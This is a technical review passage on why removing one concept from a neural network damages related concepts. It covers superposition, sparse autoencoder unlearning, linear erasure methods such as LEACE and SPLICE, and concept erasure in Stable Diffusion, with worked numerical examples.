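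Some words depended heavily on the words around them. The network could hardly restore "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better in real texts, where the surrounding words improved the result in 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Beatles". The same was true of the band members' surnames. This finding suggests how removing one concept could damage related ones, although Prieto and colleagues didn't remove any words from a trained network. Deleting the surnames would take away much of the evidence the network uses to restore "Beatles".

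The arrangement depends on the number of dimensions. With 200, the words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers also use for language models. Weight decay favors clusters because keeping features distinct takes a total squared weight of roughly one per feature, while exploiting the correlations between them can take as little as one per dimension. If real models behave the same way, removing a concept should damage related concepts less as models get wider, though these networks are far simpler than a language model.

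Concepts can also lie close together without occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to give the direction from one American city to another, and it learned to represent each city by its map coordinates. The intact network answered 98 percent of questions correctly. It answered 93 percent correctly when only the coordinates were left, and 22 percent when only the coordinates were removed. No direction in the network's internal space belongs to Denver alone, because each city is a pair of values on two shared scales. Deleting either scale therefore harms every city.

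### A shared part and a part of its own

A language model's vectors for "horse" and "donkey" may both include its vector for "animal". Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch argued in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) that a model represents a narrower concept as the vector for the broader one plus another vector at right angles to it. They first changed the coordinates of the space so that right angles would reflect independent meanings, then supported the claim with measurements on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree.

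Let a be the direction for "animal", h what is peculiar to horses and k what is peculiar to donkeys, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Suppose that

horse = 3a + h
donkey = 3a + k

Both vectors have a squared length of 10, and their cosine is 9/10. If a developer deletes only h, the horse becomes 3a, which is simply "animal", and the donkey doesn't change at all. If the developer deletes the direction of the whole horse vector, the donkey becomes

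0.3a − 0.9h + k

The donkey vector keeps 19 percent of its squared length. The part specific to donkeys, k, is intact, but the animal part, a, has shrunk to a tenth of its former size. A later layer that reads k can still detect a donkey, while one that reads a can barely detect an animal.

Adding a level to the tree produces graded damage. If e stands for "horse family" and c for "dog family", we can write horse = 3a + 2e + h, donkey = 3a + 2e + k and dog = 3a + 2c + d. Deleting the whole horse vector removes 86 percent of the donkey's squared length and 41 percent of the dog's. It removes nothing from a castle, which has none of these parts. Damage can therefore fade with distance from the target even when the parts are perfectly separate, as long as the method also deletes the shared parts.

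This keeps the separate-units view but changes the units. "Horse" is no longer an atom in Fodor's sense, and only h, the part its parent concepts don't supply, belongs to it alone. It is unclear whether most concepts have such a part. WordNet is designed as a tree, with one parent for each concept, but a horse is also a farm animal, a means of transport and a chess piece. A concept with several parents may have little that none of them supplies.

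### What single neurons contribute

The 2026 debate about neurons bears on whether networks pack unrelated things together at all. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model as computing one number and adding that multiple of a fixed vector to the activation. Earlier researchers had found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and superposition became the leading explanation.

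In October 2026, interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. A key example was an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped discover this pattern, now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. After ordinary improvements to the same network's design, without changes to its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

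Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. Roughly 90 percent of these sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) announced a test of the 90 percent figure but has not yet reported one.

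Other studies support the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with features extracted by a second network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single dominant role, though some had several.

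That sparsity is relative to model size. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far too many to inspect one by one.

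Neurons that each have a single function also don't rule out superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and all of them add their vectors to activations with 4,096 dimensions, so most of those vectors would have to overlap with others even if every neuron had only one function. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can have mixed functions without superposition, if features are at right angles to each other but their directions don't line up with the neurons.

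Collateral damage depends mostly on which concepts share a neuron. Cammarata found that in networks with less room, neurons cover broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. A neuron that responds to horses, donkeys and zebras would count as clean by this standard, but switching it off to remove horses would also damage the network's concepts of donkeys and zebras. The more consistently neurons group related concepts, the better this grouping explains why removing one damages the others, and the less random packing is needed to explain it.

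Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron can contribute to unrelated facts by adding the same concept to both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A developer who switched off this neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools might also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel.

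They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Each neuron may be readable, but no single one holds the fact, so a developer who removes it this way has to change neurons that related facts probably use too.

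## Deleting single features found by sparse autoencoders

If a network stores concepts as separate units, deleting the units for "horse" should leave "donkey" intact. Researchers usually look for these units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Deleting one concept's features without damaging related concepts would be good evidence that such units exist. Damage to related concepts is harder to interpret, because the units might not exist or the autoencoder might have failed to find them.

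### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, use the standard design. An encoder turns an activation h into a longer list z, which gives the strength of each feature. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of h from the feature directions w:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)
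ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

For a Llama model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, they trained lists of about 4,000 to 64,000 features, called dictionaries. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer designs, known as TopK, instead allow only a fixed number of active features. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

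### Choosing features and switching them off

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small versions of Gemma, Google's open language model. They measured how often each feature was active on papers related to biological weapons and on Wikipedia. They discarded features active on more than about 1 percent of Wikipedia's words and word fragments, then kept the remaining features that were most often active on the papers. This filters out features that the papers share with writing in general, but not those they share with ordinary biology.

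To change feature i from strength zᵢ to a new strength zᵢ′, a developer can add the difference to the activation:

h′ = h + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)wᵢ

Setting zᵢ′ to 0 deletes the feature. If the edit applies only where the feature is active, an activation for "donkey" that doesn't trigger the "horse" feature stays unchanged, however close the two directions are. This should damage related concepts less than deleting a direction from every activation.

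Deleting a feature by setting it to 0 didn't work for Farrell and colleagues. They studied one feature that responded to text about evolution, natural selection and mutation, and tested it on a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at 0, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. It switched to a wrong answer only when they held ("clamped") the feature at about −18 to −20, although the feature's normal strength never rose above 10.88 in the biology text they checked.

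Clamping a feature to a negative value is riskier for neighboring features than setting it to zero, because it pushes the activation past the point where the feature is absent. Suppose a feature has strength 10, and its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with another feature's direction. Setting the first feature to 0 lowers the activation's dot product with the second direction by 1, while clamping it to −20 lowers the dot product by 3.

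### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfectly trained autoencoder may not have one feature per concept. In feature splitting, a single feature in a small dictionary becomes two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a test of classifiers that used autoencoder features to recognize a word's first letter. Letting a classifier use two features instead of one made it much better at recognizing words beginning with L but made little difference for N. The autoencoder had apparently split "begins with L" but not "begins with N".

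A small dictionary might have one feature for horses, while a larger one has separate features for racehorses, cavalry and ponies. Deleting the small dictionary's "horse" feature also deletes ponies, but a developer using the larger dictionary can choose to keep them. The developer's choice of dictionary size therefore affects whether "pony" looks like part of the target or like a related concept.

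In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases where it should be active, because a more specific feature represents the general concept in its place. The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the earlier example, the horse vector was 3a + h, where a is "animal" and h is what is peculiar to horses. An autoencoder with separate features for a and h needs strengths of 3 and 1, which gives a penalty of 4λ. A single feature that points along the whole horse vector reconstructs the horse equally well with a strength of √10, or about 3.16, which gives a penalty of about 3.16λ. Training therefore favors a "horse" feature that includes "animal" and an "animal" feature that is inactive on horses.

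If a dictionary's "horse" feature has absorbed "animal", deleting the "animal" feature won't affect horses at all. Whether it affects donkeys depends on whether a donkey feature has also absorbed "animal". Deleting "horse" also removes the information that horses are animals. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so a finer dictionary isn't necessarily closer to having one feature per concept.

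### Whether two autoencoders find the same features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features turned up in both runs. If the autoencoders were discovering units that are really in the network, both runs should have found the same ones. The older design with the penalty on total strength was more consistent than TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

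The mismatch is weaker evidence against the separate-units view than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear between runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

But even the unstable features reflected structure that recurred across runs. In an artificial model whose true features were known, different runs recovered the same small subspace but divided it up differently. In the earlier network that stored each city by its map coordinates, for example, one run might find a north–south and an east–west feature while another finds two diagonals, and both pairs would describe the same map. For knowledge of this kind, runs reproduce the whole plane but not the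 individual features, so deleting a single feature removes an arbitrary part of the plane.

### How well the features separate concepts

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder features with the model's neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. Of the 80 neurons most active for each of four parts of speech, about 38 percent were common to all four. With a 16,000-feature autoencoder, the overlap fell to about 18 percent.

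Sharing a neuron need not matter if it responds differently to each concept, for instance weakly to nouns and strongly to verbs. Their separability score measures this. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of a neuron's activations on concept i, and M the average of these distributions. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score is

√[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

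The score is 0 if the neuron responds identically to every concept and 1 if the responses never overlap. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 or 2 for nouns, equally often, and 2 or 3 for verbs, equally often. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, and the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The score is the square root of the difference, √0.5, or about 0.71.

The average score for neurons in Gemma 2 2B was between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 for features in a 65,000-feature autoencoder. The improvement was largest for news topics, from 0.37 to 0.71, and smallest for emotions, from 0.32 to 0.45. Some of it may come from the scoring rule, which automatically gives a 1 to any neuron or feature that is active for only one concept. Sparse features are more likely to be active for only one. Either way, the autoencoder reduces the overlap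 between concepts but does not eliminate it.

The separation helped removal only when activations were weakened rather than switched off. The most careful method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and shrinks the activation by that proportion, so one that is 90 percent likely to be about sports keeps a tenth of its strength. On news topics, this method lowered accuracy on the target topic by 35 percentage points more than on the others when applied to neurons, and by 60 points more when applied to the 65,000-feature autoencoder. When Fereidouni and colleagues switched the relevant features off completely, accuracy fell as much on the other parts of speech as on the target one in all four Gemma autoencoders they tested.

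Across models and datasets, removal tended to be more selective when separability was higher. The correlation was 0.77 for the gradual methods and 0.66 for switching features off. Parts of speech and news topics are broad categories, so these results don't establish that a feature can separate two closely related subjects.

### What happened to related knowledge

The early removal experiments hardly tested related concepts. Farrell and colleagues used questions on hazardous biology that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly regardless of how the four options were ordered. Clamping 10 to 20 features made the model fail many of them. But for the same amount of removal, clamping damaged unrelated knowledge more than RMU, which retrains a model to scramble its activations on target text. The unrelated questions covered American history, geography, computer science and human aging, but not ordinary biology,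 for which the model presumably uses a feature for evolution and natural selection.

It is also unclear whether removal depended on the features' own directions. Farrell and colleagues tried pushing activations in random directions instead whenever the chosen features were active. This made removal much weaker in Gemma 2 2B but not in the older Gemma. In the older model, the features may have served mainly to detect biology, after which any large enough push disrupted the answer.

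*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method that uses the target features to decide when to intervene. It measures what share of the words in an input activate at least one target feature, and clamps all the target features throughout the input only if that share is higher than in 95 percent of ordinary texts. On the biology questions that Gemma 2 2B had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell to 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for RMU and 59 percent for the earlier autoencoder method. Accuracy on the unrelated questions stayed above 99 percent.

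Those questions again left out biology. In a variant of the experiment, Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features just by searching their descriptions for "Biology", and the method still outperformed RMU. Removing weapons knowledge this way could well make a model worse at ordinary biology, and the test would not have detected it.

They tested one pair of close neighbors by trying to remove the Harry Potter books from a model while keeping what it knew from a Harry Potter fan wiki. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the wiki rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. This is the best result for a close neighbor among these experiments, but it could occur even if the network doesn't store the two bodies of knowledge separately. The method only has to detect which questions are about the books, since it doesn't alter the model's response to anything else.

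A permanent edit to the weights is a harder test. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called PISCES. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. PISCES uses an autoencoder to split these vectors into features, sets the target concept's features to negative values, and writes the rebuilt vectors back into the model. It identifies the target's features by the words they make more likely. For Greek culture, for example, it selected a feature that promoted "Greek" and "Greece" but rejected one that also promoted "Italians" and "Egyptians".

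Gur-Arieh and colleagues used their method, PISCES, to remove eleven concepts, including golf, uranium and Harry Potter. They also tested the models on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after removing Harry Potter. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell to 14 percent of its original level on the removed concept, 84 percent on similar subjects and 97 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 8, 88 and 99 percent. PISCES preserved accuracy on similar subjects better than RMU, another removal method, in Gemma (84 against 77 percent), but in Llama the difference was within the margin of error.

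*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduces EMBER, a method that edits a different part of the model, the embeddings. These are the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each word or word fragment. EMBER arranges the embeddings in a table and, without using an autoencoder, factors the table into directions that each belong to only 1 percent of the entries. It then subtracts the directions shared by words such as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore". The results table gives averages over 18 concepts for Gemma 2 2B. CRISP, another method, retrains the model to suppress autoencoder features.

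| Method | Target, percent correct | Similar subjects, percent correct | MMLU, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 81.9 | 54.2 |
| EMBER | 25.3 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| CRISP | 2.1 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 10.1 | 69.1 | 53.2 |
| RMU | 7.3 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| RMU with EMBER | 12.0 | 63.8 | 51.8 |

A general benchmark such as MMLU can miss most of the harm to subjects similar to the target. CRISP cut accuracy on similar subjects by about half but barely changed the MMLU score. Part of that difference came from the question format, because the model had to write its own answers about the target and similar subjects, while MMLU was multiple-choice. When all the questions were multiple-choice, CRISP still removed 29 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy on similar subjects, compared with 5 percent on MMLU.

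Adding EMBER spared much more of the related knowledge. Some of this came from weaker removal, since accuracy on the target also rose, from 2 to 10 percent with CRISP. The edits could also remove one use of a word while leaving another intact. After one combined method removed Harry Potter, Gemma still correctly described Prince Harry. When the same method removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could describe the scent of a rose but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic movie.

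### Missing units or an imperfect tool

Much of the damage comes from how developers use the features. Suslik and colleagues retested PISCES on eight concepts with the features its developers had released. They tuned the strength and breadth of the edit in two ways, with the same model units each time. Gemma lost 48 percent of its accuracy on similar subjects when they tuned the edit to make it fail multiple-choice questions about the target, and 25 percent when they tuned it for questions with written answers, although more knowledge of the target survived in the second case.

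Autoencoders also miss features that other tools can find. Suslik and colleagues applied a large existing autoencoder to Gemma's embeddings and found usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, they found features for magic and witchcraft instead of the characters and places that EMBER had found in the same embeddings. The researchers then trained autoencoders directly on the embeddings. These scored 0.41 in Gemma, compared with 0.72 for EMBER, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines removal, preserved knowledge and fluency. An autoencoder four times larger did no better in Llama. Embeddings are unusually hard for autoencoders because a model has only one embedding per vocabulary entry, which leaves the autoencoder few examples to learn from.

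The success of PISCES likewise depended on the available features. It removed golf and baseball well, because the autoencoder had clear features for them, but did worse on uranium, for which the autoencoder had no clear feature. Across the concepts in Gemma, the better the chosen features matched the target, the less knowledge of it survived (a correlation of −0.72). The uranium result could mean that the model has no separate unit for uranium, or that this autoencoder didn't find one.

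Hatua and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by varying the size of the dictionary. They taught four language models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author. They measured selectivity by dividing the increase in prediction error on that author by the increase on the others. Enlarging the dictionary from 4,000 to 64,000 features raised this ratio from 1.1 to 5.5 in the largest GPT-2 model they used and from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the ratio fell from 2.3 to 2.0.

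A larger dictionary may help only if the model keeps the knowledge separable in the first place. If so, the autoencoder is the main limit on deleting single concepts in the larger models, while the smallest may lack separate units for the autoencoder to find. Four models are too few to establish this, and the same training settings may have suited some of them better than others.

The evidence so far points more to the tool than to concepts lacking their own units as the main cause of the damage. The amount of damage varies substantially with the dictionary, the method of finding features and the strength of the edit, which it wouldn't if missing units were the main cause. But none of the permanent edits removed a concept almost completely without harming similar subjects, so some concepts may have no unit of their own to delete.

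## The case that the removal method does the damage

A removal method can harm related concepts even if the network stores them separately, because the method may delete more than the target. The main evidence is that different methods do very different amounts of damage when they remove the same target from the same model. Rinberg and colleagues' plots of damage against distance from the target also support this explanation, since a given method produces similar curves in different models.

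Linear erasure removes a concept by deleting directions from a network's activations. Excess damage is easiest to measure there because a formula gives the smallest edit that removes the concept.

### From repeated deletion to a formula

An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, then deletes the direction the classifier relied on from every activation. A new classifier can often still detect the concept along another direction, so INLP repeats both steps for a set number of rounds or until no classifier succeeds.

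Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) that INLP can delete more directions than necessary. Their proof covers concepts that take a numerical value, with linear regression in place of the classifier. In that case, deleting one direction is always enough. Its coordinates are the covariances between each coordinate of the activation and the concept, where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This direction is usually different from the one that best predicts the concept.

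Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that removal succeeds, meaning no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear classifier gives an activation x the score w · x + b, so its average score for horses equals its score for the mean horse activation. If horses and non-horses have the same mean activation, their average scores are equal for any w, and by any standard measure of error the classifier does no better than one that gives every input the same score. If the means differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to beat a constant guess. The condition is equivalent to every coordinate of the activation having zero covariance with the concept.

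A concept can still be detected when the means are equal. Suppose all non-horses are at 0 on some line and horses are at −1 or 1 equally often. Both means are 0, but a rule that checks the distance from 0 identifies every horse.

Belrose and colleagues' method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that then covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the concept is a single number z with mean 0, the formula simplifies to

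r(x) = x − c ẑ / Var(ẑ)

where ẑ is the best linear prediction of z from the activation, Var(ẑ) is its variance, and c lists the covariances between the coordinates and z. LEACE therefore predicts the concept from the activation and subtracts from each coordinate the part that varies with the prediction.

No other linear edit that meets the condition changes the activations less than LEACE does, measured by mean squared distance. To remove a coordinate's covariance cᵢ with z, an edit must subtract a quantity that has the same covariance with z. Any linear function of the activation has the same covariance with z as with ẑ, because the prediction error z − ẑ is uncorrelated with every coordinate. The smallest quantity with the required covariance is therefore a multiple of ẑ, since adding anything uncorrelated with ẑ would make it larger. That multiple is cᵢẑ / Var(ẑ), which is what LEACE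 subtracts.

### Two correlated concepts

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and each stores one concept without noise. Both concepts have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. To remove the first concept, LEACE uses ẑ = x₁ and c = (1, 0.6). It subtracts x₁ from the first coordinate and 0.6x₁ from the second, which leaves (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁). The covariance between the second concept and the second coordinate falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

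Older methods do worse on the same example. INLP deletes x₁, then also deletes x₂ because x₂ still predicts the first concept. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) deletes the covariance direction (1, 0.6) with the simple projection formula, which doesn't adjust for the correlation between the coordinates.

| Method | Second coordinate afterwards | Its covariance with the second concept | Mean squared change to the activation |
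|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| SAL | (x₂ − 0.6x₁) / 1.36 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | x₂ − 0.6x₁ | 0.64 | 1.36 |

Whether LEACE's loss of 0.36 counts as damage depends on the purpose of the removal. LEACE's standard requires the loss, because an intact x₂ would still predict the first concept with a correlation of 0.6. Any linear edit that meets this standard can keep only multiples of x₂ − 0.6x₁. The standard makes sense for a hiring tool that must not use gender even indirectly, for example by inferring it from someone's profession.

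A developer who wants to remove the concept of a horse from a model probably doesn't mind if someone can still guess from a stable that a horse is nearby. The network in this example gives each concept its own coordinate, so deleting x₁ would be enough for that purpose and would leave the second concept intact. The loss of 0.36 is then damage caused by defining success too broadly.

### The same concept removed at different costs

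Belrose and colleagues compared these methods by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from single layers of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories, and afterward no linear classifier could do better than that guess.

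The two methods also harmed BERT's predictions most at different layers. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, while INLP did the most harm at layer 6. A researcher who used only INLP might have concluded that BERT relies most on parts of speech at layer 6, even though the damage could have come from the hundreds of other dimensions INLP deleted.

In another experiment, researchers removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a larger language model, using two methods, LEACE and SAL. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions had no visible effect. Some of the increase with LEACE presumably comes from losing the target concept itself, because a model that can't tell nouns from verbs will predict words badly. But both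 methods remove all linear information about the target, so the much larger increase with SAL suggests that it also removed other useful information. SAL did worse than LEACE in all seven models.

### Preserving what another task needs

LEACE keeps the total change small, but it does not account for which parts of the activation matter. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which also keeps the covariance between the activations and a second, chosen concept exactly the same.

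In the two-concept example, SPLICE divides LEACE's remainder, x₂ − 0.6x₁, by 0.64. This brings the covariance with the second concept back to 1, but the correlation is 0.8 with either method, so SPLICE recovers no information. It makes the remaining signal stronger, but changes the activations more than LEACE does (2.13 versus 1.36).

A stronger signal can still help if the later layers stay unchanged, because training fitted them to signals of a certain size. Holstege and colleagues prove that if a developer instead retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations, without a penalty on large weights, all methods that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions. Some of the damage from LEACE therefore comes from a mismatch with the rest of the network, which retraining could also fix.

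SPLICE helps most when the concepts are strongly correlated. Holstege and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, chosen so that 90 percent of the men were professors and 90 percent of the women were not. LEACE kept only 7 percent of the squared size of the covariance with "professor", and SAL kept 0.1 percent. SPLICE kept all of it, by design. With all 28 professions in the dataset, which are less closely tied to gender, SPLICE had little room to improve on LEACE, which lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points without any retraining.

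They also tried to remove gender stereotypes from Llama models without removing facts about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. They measured how much a one-unit increase in a profession's factual link to men multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she". In Llama 2 7B, this multiplier was 15.7 before the edit, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it was 19.0, 7.7 and 13.4. SPLICE's exact guarantee covers only the covariance, not the model's behavior. The factual link was stronger after SPLICE than after LEACE in both models, but it rose above its original strength in Llama 2 and fell below it in Llama 3.

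### Correcting the direction with concepts to keep

The same idea applies to image generators. In Stable Diffusion, words influence the image through cross-attention layers, where each word contributes a list of numbers called a value. A method called AdaVD removes a concept by subtracting the target's direction from these values while the model runs. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that this direction also contains structure the target shares with other concepts. The direction for a celebrity, for example, includes features common to faces.

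Their method, CARE, replaces the target's direction t with

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

The rows of B are the values of the M concepts to keep (M is six by default), and I is the identity matrix. Taking the inverse shrinks the parts of t that are prominent in those concepts. The number γ controls how much protection they get. If γ is very large, d points the same way as t and CARE does the same as AdaVD.

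In the earlier example, horse = 3a + h and donkey = 3a + k, where a stands for "animal", and deleting the whole horse direction removed 81 percent of donkey's squared length. If donkey is the only concept to keep and γ is 0.5, CARE instead deletes the direction 0.43a + h − 0.86k. This removes only 1 percent of donkey's squared length, but it turns horse into roughly 2.5a − 0.2h + k, which is almost the same as donkey.

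Upman and colleagues removed the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured how much pictures of Mickey Mouse changed. They used FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, so a lower score means less change. The FID was 4.4 with CARE, 5.7 with AdaVD and 118 with MACE, an older method that retrains the model. MACE and AdaVD removed Snoopy about equally well, and CARE slightly better, according to a program that scores how well a picture matches a description. When they removed the actor Bruce Lee, the FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 13.1 with AdaVD and 5.9 with CARE.

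Upman and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from AdaVD's evaluation instead of rerunning those methods, so small differences may not mean much. But a drop from 118 to about 5 for the same target in the same model is hard to explain unless the removal method causes most of the damage.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

LEACE guarantees only that no linear classifier can detect the concept. Removing any remaining nonlinear information about it takes further edits, and each one could harm other concepts. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural inputs produce activations in only a small, structured part of the space, called a manifold. An edit that moves an activation off the manifold may disturb other concepts for no benefit.

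The method, MANCE, trains a small neural network to detect the concept and finds the change to each activation that would most affect the detector's output. It then finds the activation's nearest neighbors among unedited activations and keeps only the part of the change that lies along directions in which those neighbors vary. It moves the activation a short step in the resulting direction and repeats the process, retraining the detector every eight rounds.

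Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE on 13 language models with three target concepts each. An edit could lower accuracy by at most one percentage point on a concept meant to survive, such as profession when the target was gender. Within that limit, a new nonlinear classifier could still detect the target 19.1 points better than guessing after LEACE. Adding MANCE cut this to 1.5 points. The improvement is therefore more complete removal within the same damage limit, not less damage.

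The restriction to natural directions seems responsible. A version of MANCE with extra preparatory steps left 1.6 points of detectable information and stayed within the limit in 33 of the 39 tests. With steps of similar size but no restriction, it left 5.7 points and stayed within the limit in 20.

### Removing 25 concepts one at a time

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) mapped how removing each of 25 concepts affects the others. They took the concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and sorted them into five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one central concept and four that an image classifier often confused with it. For example, the classifier listed "Clumber spaniel" among its ten best guesses for 315 of 500 generated pictures of an English springer.

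To remove a concept from Stable Diffusion v1.4, they trained the model to respond to the concept's name as it had previously responded to an empty prompt. The edited model then drew 500 pictures of each of the 25 concepts. Let G₀(j) be the share of pictures of concept j that the classifier recognized before the removal, counting its five best guesses, and Gᵢ(j) the share after the removal of concept i. The damage is

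Δ(i, j) = G₀(j) − Gᵢ(j)

The damage was mostly limited to closely related concepts. Removing "English springer" made the model much worse at the other four dogs and left most vehicles, instruments and buildings unchanged. Removing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on most of the 25 concepts. Stricter measures, such as counting only the classifier's top prediction, showed some weaker damage to less related concepts.

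Removing one concept could also harm a second more than removing the second harmed the first. The shared-features view predicts this when one concept has more features than the other, but it may also happen because some concepts are easier to disrupt.

"Oboe" and "bell cote", a small shelter for church bells, got worse no matter which concept Bui and colleagues removed. The original model already drew both poorly, with recognition rates of roughly 60 to 80 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent for most of the others. In Stable Diffusion v2.1, the weakly learned concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", and those two always suffered. A more likely cause than overlap in meaning is that the extra training slightly disturbed the whole model, and the concepts it drew least reliably failed first. Overlap can't explain why removing "spaniel" harms "oboe".

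### Choosing what replaces the target

Bui and colleagues then kept the same targets and changed what the model learned to draw instead. For the central concept of each group, they tried seven replacements: a synonym, two close relatives, the broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage but hardly removed the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Replacing "English springer" with the broader category "dog" still damaged other dog concepts. In all five groups, the replacement that best preserved other concepts while still removing the target was a closely related concept, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

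This experiment is good evidence that much of the damage is avoidable, because only the replacement varied. A close relative probably works well as a replacement because the model can keep most of what it already does. It can still draw a spaniel in response to "English springer" and has to change only the details that distinguish the two breeds. CARE had a similar effect in the horse example, where the horse turned into something close to a donkey.

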